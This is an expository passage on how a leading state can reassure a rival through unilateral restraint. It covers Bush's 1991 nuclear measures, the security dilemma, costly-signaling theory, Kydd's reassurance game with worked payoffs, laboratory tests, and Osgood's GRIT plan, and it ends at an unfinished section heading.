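# Unilateral restraint by a leading power as reassurance to its rival

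## Why a stronger state's promise of restraint is hard to believe

A state that is ahead of its rival sometimes wants to convince the rival that it does not intend to attack or exploit it, an effort political scientists call reassurance. States usually do this through a treaty, in which each side gives something up on condition that the other does too. A state can also take a unilateral initiative, which is a step of restraint taken without a prior agreement and without requiring the rival to do the same, though the state may hope for reciprocation, a comparable step in return. The Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union produced several such initiatives, and the question of when a rival believes them now arises again between the states that lead in artificial intelligence.

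One of the largest acts of unilateral restraint came on 27 September 1991, when President George H.W. Bush announced a set of nuclear measures in a televised address. According to the transcript at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and destroy its nuclear artillery shells. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, the kinds meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Its strategic bombers, which according to the National Security Archive had stood loaded and ready since 1957, would come off alert. No treaty required any of this. Bush said negotiations would only keep the short-range weapons in place while the talks dragged on. He urged Moscow to take matching steps but did not wait for its answer.

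A Soviet planner had reason to doubt that Bush's speech showed what the United States intended. Bush had just explained that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat, so the artillery shells he was giving up had lost most of their purpose. Some of the warheads from the ships would go into central storage and could be brought back in a crisis. In the same speech, Bush asked Congress to fully fund the B-2 bomber and SDI, the American missile-defence programme. *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, an analysis in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the missiles aboard a single Trident submarine, which the plan did not affect, could still destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities within half an hour.

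### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Each state has to look after its own safety, and many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state that builds a navy alarms other states with coasts. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet could never bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germans knew that in any quarrel the British navy could seize their colonies and trade, whatever Britain's intentions.

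Restraint may not even occur to the people in charge. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the consequences if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but left out the case in which neither built.

Jervis thought that fear of ruin does the most to drive the security dilemma. A state that could not survive being cheated must react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, while one that could survive it can wait and see. A leading power therefore has more room than other states to hold back first. But if it is safe because it is more powerful than the others, that safety, Jervis wrote, "provides a base from which it can exploit others". The others have little leverage to make it behave well, so they grow apprehensive and arm.

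### Not knowing what the leader wants

In game theory, a state's type is what it privately wants. The two types that matter for reassurance are an aggressive state, which would exploit a weaker rival, and a restrained state, which would not. The rival can observe what the state does and says, but not its type.

A rival cannot learn a leading power's intentions by asking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why. Suppose a leading power announces that it has no designs on its rival, and that the rival would lower its guard on hearing this. A restrained power would make the announcement, but so would an aggressive one, because it wants the rival to lower its guard. The rival can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement. A statement that an aggressive state could make as easily as a restrained one is called cheap talk.

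In the weeks before the First World War, a sincere Russian warning failed to convince Germany, while a German pretence partly misled Britain. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same if bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. On Fearon's reading, the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

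Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found that talk can fail to produce cooperation even between two states that wish each other no harm. In their model, each state is very slightly unsure whether existing weapons favor a surprise attack. Each may be certain that the other would return cooperation, and certain that the other is certain of this, but a doubt remains somewhere further along the chain of beliefs about beliefs. That doubt is enough to make both refuse to cooperate, even when one side can send messages beforehand.

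A rival that can't rely on promises looks at acts instead. A costly signal is an act that is informative because an aggressive state would be less willing to bear its costs. If restrained states perform the act and aggressive ones do not, the outcome is separating, and the rival can tell the two types apart. If both types perform it, or neither does, the outcome is pooling, and the rival learns nothing. The act might cost an honest state almost nothing and still be believable, as long as it would be costly for a state that is lying about its restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes this point central to his comparison of promises and threats.

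### Knowing, and still not trusting

Even a rival that knew the leader's intentions might not be reassured. A commitment problem exists when a rival disbelieves a promise, even a sincere one, because the state making it will have reason to break it once it is stronger. Fearon argues that in 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But nothing would have made Russia keep the promise once it had grown stronger, so the promise was not worth proposing.

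Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced the matter to a short calculation. Imagine two states dividing something worth 1 in every year. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and next year with probability 0.7, and a war destroys a tenth of the prize for good. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining nine-tenths, or 0.45 a year. If it waits, the rising state can demand next year what war would then bring it, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which leaves the declining state 0.37. The rising state can hand over everything this year, but one good year does not make up for a long run of bad ones. In general a patient declining state prefers to fight when

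Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. An attack on these grounds is a preventive war, made now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. The attacker need not expect an invasion. In Fearon's phrase, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift in power can satisfy Powell's inequality. A rival with nuclear weapons therefore has little reason to attack a state that is pulling ahead, but it still has strong reason to build more arms and look for allies.

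Fearon and Powell assume that what states want stays fixed, but Jervis did not. He wrote that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds change, new people take office, and new opportunities arise.

Fearon saw one solution, which is for the rising state to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. The state can gain from this because a rival with less to fear from the future has less reason to attack. He saw the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that took new territory was expected to allow its neighbours comparable gains, as an example.

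Restraint is also weaker evidence of a state's intentions while its power is growing. Yoder argues that a rising state has good reason to behave well whatever its intentions, since trying to seize gains early would provoke opposition while it was still weak enough to suffer from it. Americans who watched China cooperate with existing institutions in the early 2000s could not easily infer its aims, because an ambitious China would have cooperated too. A state is least constrained at the height of its power, so its conduct then is the best evidence of what it wants. Restraint by a leading state whose advantage is steady or shrinking is therefore better evidence than the same restraint by one whose advantage is still growing.

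### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classified the losses a state can attach to a promise by whether they come now or later and whether their size depends on the state keeping the promise.

| Kind of cost | Definition | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | A price paid now, whatever the state does later | A wedding deposit that no one will refund | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
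| Installment cost | A price paid later, whatever the state does | A lease with years to run | Guarding and staffing that base year after year |
| Tying hands | A price to be paid later, only if the promise is broken | Telling all one's friends that one has stopped smoking | A public pledge that voters will punish a president for breaking |
| Reducible cost | A price paid now and recovered if the promise is kept | Packing one's bags before threatening to move out | Evacuating the families of troops from a base that may come under attack |

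Real signals combine these kinds of cost. The nuclear base has both a sunk cost and an installment cost, and Kennedy's evacuation of families from Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis accompanied a naval blockade that was likely to bring months of expense and risk.

In December 2017 Quek tested the four types of cost (sunk, installment, tied-hands and reducible) on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a piece of territory, and that X had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale running up to "extremely costly". A reducible cost made the threat more believable even at 2, while the other three did so only at 10. The participants were ordinary citizens judging unnamed countries, and the signal was a threat, so the result is at best a hint about how officials would judge a promise of restraint.

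Promises of restraint can carry the same four kinds of cost. A government that converts a missile factory to make tractors pays now and earns the money back only as long as it does not return to making missiles, so the conversion is a reducible cost. Tying hands is harder because voters tend to punish a leader for backing down from a rival and forgive one who turns tougher. As Yoder notes, breaking a promise of restraint may therefore do a leader very little political harm at home.

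### Burning resources and becoming weaker

Whether a costly act reduces the state's ability to hurt its rival matters as much as when the state bears the cost. Some costly acts leave that ability unchanged, and Quek calls the pure case "burning money".

Suppose that any leader would gain 5 from a rival's trust by avoiding an arms race, and that an aggressive leader would gain 4 more by exploiting the rival once it relaxed. A restrained leader would then burn up to 5 in resources to win that trust, and an aggressive leader up to 9. Because an aggressive leader would match any amount a restrained one was willing to burn, the rival cannot tell them apart by burned resources alone.

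If the leader destroys the forces it would need for exploitation, and this reduces its own security by 2, a restrained leader still comes out 3 ahead. An aggressive leader also ends up with 3, because it loses the extra 4 it hoped for. If it could seize something worth more than 3 by keeping its forces and striking at once, it will refuse to destroy them, which reveals its aims. If it does destroy them, the rival misreads its wishes but faces a state less able to act on them. Giving up strength therefore also eases the commitment problem, as long as the state cannot quickly rebuild what it destroyed.

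A state that weakens itself against its rival usually weakens itself against everyone else too, and Yoder argues that this discourages even restrained states from doing so. Bush distinguished the rival from other threats, telling his audience that "power-hungry tyrants" elsewhere still required a strong American military.

### Whether intentions can be known at all

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato think that reassurance between great powers is almost bound to fail. They are offensive realists, who hold that the lack of any authority above states pushes even peaceable ones to compete for power. Mearsheimer argues that no state can be certain that a well-armed rival will not attack, so the safest course is to be stronger than all its neighbors. For Rosato, a rival's declarations, interests and actions are consistent with both benign and hostile intentions, and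 nobody can directly observe what a state will intend in ten years. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he argues that great powers cannot be confident that their peers are peaceful, so they arm and set off spirals of action and reaction. He holds that the United States and the Soviet Union kept mistrusting each other and competing for advantage even as the Cold War ended.

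Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the offensive realists' sharpest argument as a "Goldilocks problem". An aggressive state will also take a step of restraint that is safe and gives up little, in order to lull its rival, while a restrained state will not dare to take a dangerous one. The offensive realists say that steps between these extremes are very rare.

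Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd disagree with Rosato, and in 2015 they published a reply with two colleagues, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Glaser has long argued that a state unsure of its rival's intentions must also consider the danger of a needless arms race, and that cooperating can be the smaller risk. Kydd argues that aggressive and restrained states lose equally if the rival betrays them, but only the aggressive state gives up a gain by cooperating. The aggressive state is therefore always less willing to cooperate, and in his formal model there is some size of first cooperative step that only a restrained state will take.

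The two camps apply different standards of proof. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident of another's intentions. Kydd asks whether an act can shift its estimate of those intentions enough to change what it does, which is a much less demanding standard. Yoder and Haynes conclude that a rational state cannot ignore the information in a costly act and assume the worst, though leaders under stress may well do so. They also note that Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result assumes states can only talk. The sceptics have a stronger case about the future, because a signal sent today reveals only what a government wants today. After a change of government, the rival can rely only on whatever the leading power is no longer able to do.

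Judging a particular act of restraint therefore means asking four things about it.

1. What did the state give up? It may have been words, money or the ability to hurt its rival, and some things are much quicker to get back than others.
2. Who was ahead, and in what? A state can lead in warheads and trail in tanks, and a concession in a field where it has plenty to spare proves less.
3. What could the rival see? Destroying a warhead in a closed plant may cost as much as pulling a division out of a foreign city, but only the division's departure is plain to everyone.
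4. What did the rival do? A matching cut suggests belief without proving it. Bush himself remarked in 1991 that the Soviet arsenal had become more of a burden than a protection, and a government may be glad to shed a burden whatever it thinks of the other side's motives.

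## The reassurance game and its laboratory test

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modeled reassurance as a two-player game to work out when a step of restraint can be both a big enough sacrifice to be believed and safe enough to take. He developed the game in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and illustrated it with Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

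### Two players, two rounds

Each player is either restrained or aggressive (Kydd calls them trustworthy and untrustworthy). Kydd defines trust as a player's estimate of the probability that the other side is restrained. In each of two rounds, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting their forces, or to defect, by keeping or enlarging them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, so a player who cooperates runs the same risk as a state that takes a unilateral initiative.

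A restrained state would cooperate if it were certain that the other side would too. Game theorists call its position a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. An aggressive state does best by cheating whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. For both types, the worst outcome is to cooperate and be cheated. Two restrained states have nothing to fight about, but each may still cheat if it thinks the other is too likely to be aggressive.

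After the first round, each player sees what the other did and revises its estimate of the other's type. The second round is the same game with different stakes. Kydd's central result is that restrained states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than aggressive states are. The size of the first-round stakes then determines whether the players' moves reveal their types.

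### A worked example

The numbers below are for a simplified version of the game and are not Kydd's own. They follow the order of preferences in Yoder and Haynes's restatement of his model.

| Outcome for the player | Restrained | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| It cheats a rival that cooperates | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival cheats | −1 | −1 |

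Suppose trust is 0.5 on both sides and the game has only one round. Even if every restrained rival cooperated, a restrained state that cooperated would be equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, for an average of 0, while defecting would average 0.25. It would therefore defect, and so would a restrained rival. Cooperation in a single round is worthwhile only for a state that is at least two-thirds sure that the other side is restrained.

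Now suppose the stakes are split between two rounds, with a share s in the first and the rest in the second. Restrained rivals cooperate in the first round, and in the second they cooperate only with a player that cooperated in the first. Aggressive rivals defect in both rounds.

If a restrained state cooperates, half the time it meets another restrained state and gets the full 1 over the two rounds. Otherwise it loses s and then stops cooperating, so its average is 0.5 − 0.5s. If it defects, half the time it gets 0.5s by cheating a restrained rival, and nobody cooperates afterwards, so its average is 0.25s. Cooperating is better as long as s is below two thirds.

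An aggressive state that defects at once gets 1.5s half the time, or 0.75s on average. If it instead copies the restrained state's step, half the time it gains s in the first round and 1.5(1 − s) by cheating its trusting rival in the second, and the other half it loses s. That averages 0.75 − 0.75s, which is worse than defecting at once if s is above one half.

A first step of between one half and two thirds of the stakes therefore separates the types. Here are the average payoffs for three sizes of step:

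| Share of stakes in the first round | Restrained: cooperate / defect | Aggressive: copy / defect at once | Who takes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.15 | Both types |
| 0.6 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.45 | Restrained only |
| 0.8 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.60 | Neither type |

An aggressive state gladly takes the small step, because it can still seize the remaining four fifths of the stakes once the rival has relaxed. But if every aggressive state took the step, the rival would learn nothing from it. The rival's trust would stay at 0.5, short of the two thirds it needs, and it would refuse to cooperate in the second round. According to Yoder and Haynes, aggressive states in this situation take the step only some of the time, and restrained states respond to it with cooperation only some of the time.

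With the large step, a restrained state has a 50% chance of losing 0.8. It does better by defecting, even though that makes it look aggressive.

The model has other outcomes. If trust starts high and the first step is small, both restrained and aggressive states take it. Restrained states learn nothing from this but keep cooperating, and aggressive states cheat them in the second round. In another outcome, every state defects in both rounds. This can happen at any level of trust, since a state that expects only defection has no reason to cooperate. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set this outcome aside, reasoning that restrained states with enough trust would not settle for it when they could both do better. That is harder to assume of two states that have been arming against each other for decades.

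### How low trust can go

The range of useful steps moves with trust. If t is the level of trust, a step in this example separates the types when

1.5t / (1 + t) < s < t / (1 − 0.5t).

At a trust level of 0.6, a step works if its size is between 0.56 and 0.86 of the stakes. At 0.4 the range narrows to between 0.43 and 0.50, and at 0.3 it almost disappears. Below two sevenths, or about 0.29, no step works.

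Kydd's book reached a more hopeful conclusion, that restrained states could find a suitable set of signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use support this, though the range of suitable signals shrinks towards nothing as trust approaches zero. In their version, cheating is worth as much to an aggressive state as mutual cooperation is to a restrained one. In the example above, it is worth 50% more. If trust is very low, an aggressive state gives up little by cooperating in the first round, since its rival will probably defect anyway. Because the aggressive state in the example has more to gain in the second round, it will then run a greater risk than a restrained state would, and Kydd's condition for reassurance fails. His conclusion therefore holds if an aggressive state has no more to gain by cheating than a restrained one has by cooperating,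 but otherwise it may not.

A state's own strength also matters. Suppose the leading state were strong enough to lose only half as much as before if its rival cheated it, with everything else in the example unchanged. A restrained leader would then be willing to take a first step of any size. But an aggressive leader would also be willing to copy larger steps. The smallest step it would refuse would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 of the stakes, so the rival would have reason to ask for a larger step.

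### The laboratory test

Kydd's game assumes that players do the arithmetic above correctly. Yoder and Haynes tested whether real people do, and published the results in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2021. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. The 18 sessions had 24 to 43 games each and produced 8,046 observations.

For every game, the computer paired the players at random and made each of them "benign" or "hostile", the experimenters' names for restrained and aggressive. Players knew their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The payoffs for the second round were always these:

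| Outcome for the player | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player cheats a cooperating partner | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates and the partner cheats | $0 | $0 |

The first round's payoffs came in six sizes, from 0.2 times to twice these amounts. The range of one half to two thirds in the worked example corresponds to a first round worth between one and two times the second. After seeing each other's first choice, the players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and said how confident they were. Then they played the second round.

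Yoder and Haynes designed their experiment to favor the theory, reasoning that if it failed in the best conditions, it would be unlikely to do well in worse ones. They combined three levels of trust with six sizes of first round. If benign players behaved as the model assumes, they should have cooperated in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations, and every pair of them should have cooperated in the second round in 14.

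The direction of the effects matched the model. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round was of middling size, and much less often when it was very small or very large. Benign players were about equally willing to cooperate in the first round while it was worth up to 0.6 times the second, and became much less willing above that. Hostile players' cooperation declined sooner, falling sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. Cooperation was therefore stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes of the first round were higher. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated when the first round was smallest, and nearly 85 percent when it was largest. Players also trusted a partner more after cooperation at high stakes than at low stakes.

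But they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, at best just over 40 percent of pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round. With trust at two thirds, the highest rate was 54 percent, in a condition where the model predicts 100 percent. A pair counts only if both players cooperate, so if players had chosen independently, 54 percent of pairs would mean that about 73 percent of individual players cooperated. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the first round was of medium size. These results count against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance.

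Part of the shortfall could have been sensible, since a careful player will defect if other people defect more than they should. Yoder and Haynes therefore calculated which choice would have earned the most given how people in the laboratory actually behaved. By that standard, benign players still defected 43 percent of the time in first rounds where they should have cooperated. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

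Fear of losing money may explain some of this, but the benign players who defected in the first round when they should have cooperated also judged their partners less accurately. When their partner cooperated, their stated trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators, and they did not improve with practice. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually assume the worst, and offensive realists may be describing those people accurately.

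It is hard to say how far this applies to governments. Officials have more experience than students and may calculate better. Yoder and Haynes answer that many of their players were economics majors, who are better equipped than most people to understand the incentives, and that optimists must now show that officials would do better. Conditions in the laboratory were also easier than in the world, whoever was playing. Every player knew the exact odds of meeting a hostile partner, recognized cooperation on sight, and knew how much a partner gave up by cooperating, while rival governments argue about all three.

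### Doubts about weapons and meanings

In Kydd's game the players are unsure only of each other's wishes. In Acharya and Ramsay's model they are instead unsure whether weapons favor attack or defence, and cooperation collapses. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which has the advantage. A state whose reading clearly favors attack will defect. A state whose reading favors attack a little less knows that the other side's reading is equally likely to favor attack more or less than its own does, so there is a fair chance that the other side will defect, and it defects too. The same reasoning applies to the next reading toward defence, and so on, until even states that are certain the defence has the advantage refuse to cooperate.

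The argument holds only if defection is the safer choice for a state that thinks its rival has an even chance of cooperating. The worked example meets this condition, because a restrained state there has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate before cooperating itself.

Talk does not restore cooperation in their model, and under some conditions it fails even when each side can send one of two messages. They contrast this with earlier work by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, in which talk makes cooperation more likely because each side is unsure only of what arming costs the other. A state can usefully tell its rival about its own costs, but talk cannot remove a doubt about the weapons when both states share it.

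In the laboratory, everyone agreed on what counted as cooperation, which is true of only some real issues. *Offsetting Uncertainty*, by Haynes and Yoder, examines cases in which what counts as cooperation depends on what the other side wants, and finds that uncertainty on both sides makes signals more honest. A state that does not know what its rival would welcome has little to gain by pretending, so it pursues its own aims, and the rival can learn a good deal by watching it. The paper's historical case is the split between China and the Soviet Union. The result does little to help a state that is cutting its arms to reassure a rival, because an aggressive state also knows that its rival would like it to have fewer missiles, and can cut them to appear cooperative.

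The game also assumes that the two rounds concern the same issue. Kydd suggested that the first could be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty. Yoder objects that states may agree on one issue and clash on another, so good behavior over trade is weak evidence of intentions elsewhere. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over matters in the Western Hemisphere that Britain cared about much less than the Americans did. Once those disputes were settled in America's favor, the two turned out to want much the same things in the wider world. Apparent agreement on one issue can also mislead. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany reassured Britain and France by presenting its demands as a matter of reuniting Germans. A rival will therefore want to know whether an act of restraint concerns the issue that worries it.

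### Restraint as a test of the rival

The leading state can also learn about its rival through restraint. This matters most to a leader whose advantage is shrinking, since a rising rival's good behavior proves little. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argues that the leader can learn more by withdrawing from a region. Without the leader's pressure, an aggressive rival is tempted to take what it wants there, so continued cooperation is much better evidence of the rival's intentions. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a University of Virginia dissertation, illustrates the idea with Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere, which led to friendship with the United States, and with the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War. If the rival turns out to be aggressive, the leader learns this but loses the region.

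A leader can also get better evidence of a rising state's intentions by partly containing it. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, found that limited containment, short of war, gives a rising state less reason to send dishonest signals, because an aggressive state that will meet some opposition whatever it does gains less by pretending to be peaceful.

The same holds in the worked example, where the rival is judging the leader. Suppose the rival keeps some of its defences even when it cooperates, so that an aggressive leader who cheats it in the second round gains only 1.2 instead of 1.5. The smallest step that separates the types falls from 0.50 to 0.44 of the stakes, and the lowest level of trust at which any step works falls from about 0.29 to 0.15. The rival's wariness after a generous gesture is part of what makes the gesture informative, though the leader may find it insulting.

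Publicity can matter too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two sides, each with a succession of decision makers who remember things the other side cannot see. Well-meaning players sacrifice something to reassure the other side only when something alarming has happened, and even then not every time, because aggressive players copy them. Even a small chance that these private exchanges will leak turns the pair's history into a public reputation, which can lead to lasting peace or trap them in lasting conflict.

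### What a hawkish audience learns

The laboratory players who most needed reassurance learned least from it. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports a similar pattern in two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals changed people's beliefs on average, but the people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, and opinion ended up more divided than before. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their outlook and look for flaws in evidence that does not.

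Some of that division would appear even among people with no bias. For example, restrained states might be three times as likely as aggressive ones to take a certain step. After seeing that step, someone who had put the chance that the other side is restrained at 50 percent should raise it to 75, and someone who had put it at 10 percent should raise it to 25. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50. The more hawkish of the two is also still far below the two-thirds chance that the worked example requires for cooperation.

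A hawk who is motivated to doubt the gesture moves less than that. If the hawk halves the weight of the evidence, treating the step as only one and a half times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an unrestrained one, the estimated chance that the state is restrained rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent. The hawk can then honestly say they considered the gesture and found it unconvincing.

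This matters because the people who judge a rival's intentions for a government often have the job of preparing for the worst. A gesture that would win over the average citizen may not persuade them. A larger one might do more, but the model shows why a restrained state may be afraid to make it. The alternative is to make several smaller ones. If each step counted as separate evidence, three would bring the unbiased hawk past two thirds, but the motivated sceptic would need eight. A government that has taken two or three steps without an answer will be under pressure at home to stop.

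## Osgood's plan for graduated concessions and Kennedy's 1963 test halt

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that one side announce a series of conciliatory steps and keep carrying them out for a considerable time, even if the other side did nothing. He named the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and called it "an arms race in reverse". In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other has, without any agreement to do so, and Osgood thought that concessions could follow one another in the same way.

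In June 1963, about a year after the book came out, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), presented these months as a trial of Osgood's kind of strategy. His critics can point to other possible reasons for the treaty, including secret talks already under way and fear after the Cuban missile crisis.

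### The rules of GRIT

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, printed six of Osgood's rules in an article on unilateral initiatives. A government that followed them would:

1. announce each step publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form;
2. continue the series over a long period, whether or not the other side responded at once, and even if new quarrels broke out elsewhere;
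3. spread the steps across different parts of the world and different fields, such as science, trade, law and disarmament;
4. give the other side no way of predicting, before the announcement, what the next step would be or when and where it would come;
5. take greater risks only as far as the other side had responded;
6. mean what it was doing, since allies and enemies would soon notice if it did not.

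Osgood also wanted the government to carry out each step on the announced date, without first getting a promise that its rival would reciprocate. No step could remove the government's ability to answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation or to resist a smaller attack with conventional forces. He thought a government could take small risks because its deterrent was secure. He restated the plan in 1980 with ten criteria. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that the new list put much more emphasis on protecting the state that went first in case its rival took advantage.

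The announcements let the rival check the government's word against its conduct. If a government says in March that it will close a base on 1 June and then does so, the rival has seen it keep a promise it could have broken. Ten kept promises in different fields are harder to explain away than one, because the rival cannot attribute them all to one weapon becoming outdated. Since the government invites a response but doesn't demand one, the rival can choose its own without appearing to give in. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz was stricter, writing in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) that a step counts as genuine only if no demand for a reciprocal act comes before or after it.

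### Small steps and large ones

Tit-for-tat is the rule of cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's last move. If two players who follow it both defect in the same round, they will go on defecting forever, because each keeps copying the other. A player following Osgood's plan, known as GRIT, can break this cycle, but it must make several unanswered concessions before it knows whether the other side will respond.

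| | Tit-for-tat | GRIT | Kydd's reassurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | One cooperative move | An announced series of small steps | One step large enough to put off an aggressive state |
| If the rival does not respond | Defect on the next move | Continue for a time at low risk | Stop cooperating |
| If the rival responds | Go on cooperating | Take larger steps | Cooperate on the remaining stakes |
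| What is supposed to persuade the rival | The certainty of repayment in kind | A record of kept promises | The size of the risk |

Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large enough to convince the adversary that the change was real. Kydd's model gives reason to doubt that one step can do both. In the last section's worked example, an aggressive state was willing to take a step worth a fifth of the stakes, so the rival learned nothing from it.

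Osgood's answer was to enlarge the steps as the rival responded, but this creates a different problem. Suppose two states divide the same stakes into four steps worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. As before, an aggressive state that cheats on a step gains one and a half times the step's value, its partner loses the step's value, and cooperation ends.

| When the aggressive state cheats | Its total gain | Its partner's total |
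|---|---|---|
| On the first step | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| On the second | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| On the third | 0.75 | 0 |
| On the fourth | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An aggressive state does best by cooperating fully until the last and largest step. Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood quotes, similarly objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state will prove trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and that the temptation to exploit the other side grows with each round.

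The partner can foresee this. In the worked example, it would refuse the fourth step unless it was at least two-thirds sure that the other side was trustworthy. The first three steps have not raised its trust, because an aggressive state would have taken them too. An aggressive state that expects the refusal will cheat on the third step instead, and the same reasoning then applies to the second.

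Dividing the stakes limits the damage from cheating. A state that risked everything in one step and was cheated would lose 1, while the worst loss in the table is 0.1. This holds only if the victim loses no more than it staked on that step. A state that has relaxed its defences everywhere by the fourth step may lose much more.

Osgood was less worried about hidden aggression than Kydd was. He thought that tension itself distorted how each side viewed the other, so that each saw its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat. If two restrained states are in that position, a long run of friendly acts might correct the mistake even though no single act proves anything. Horowitz doubted this because he thought the Cold War was a matter of national interests, that years of hostility had hardened both sides' positions, and that officials under stress would not respond reasonably to reasonable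 gestures. He also expected workers in arms factories, whose jobs depended on the rivalry, to fear such steps.

### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of Osgood's plan in a series of experiments. Subjects usually played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had scripted.

Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, tested how tough a player should be before turning conciliatory. Sixty women first threatened to take ten points from an opponent if it did not cooperate. When a subject carried out the threat, the opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. The opponent then began promising to cooperate and kept every promise. In the first block of these rounds, subjects who had lost 10 points to retaliation, the same as their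 own penalty, cooperated more than those who had lost 5 or 20. This fits Osgood's view that conciliation works best from a state that can defend itself and does not overreact.

A 1981 experiment compared a conditional offer of cooperation with an unconditional one. After the tenth round, some subjects received a handwritten note from their opponent with the message "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note that promised cooperation outright and explained that this was how both players could earn the most. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, and the outright promise increased it more. The difference was clearest in the third block of rounds, when the opponent cooperated every time and was therefore easiest to exploit.

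In another experiment, 120 subjects had six choices in each round instead of the usual two. An opponent who combined GRIT with tit-for-tat did no better than one who used GRIT alone.

These results show that people tend to respond well to a sincere and consistent partner. But the scripted opponent in the conciliatory rounds always kept its word, so the results don't show whether people can recognize such a partner. Yoder and Haynes's players, whose partners could profit by pretending to be sincere, were much slower to trust.

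### Forty years of records

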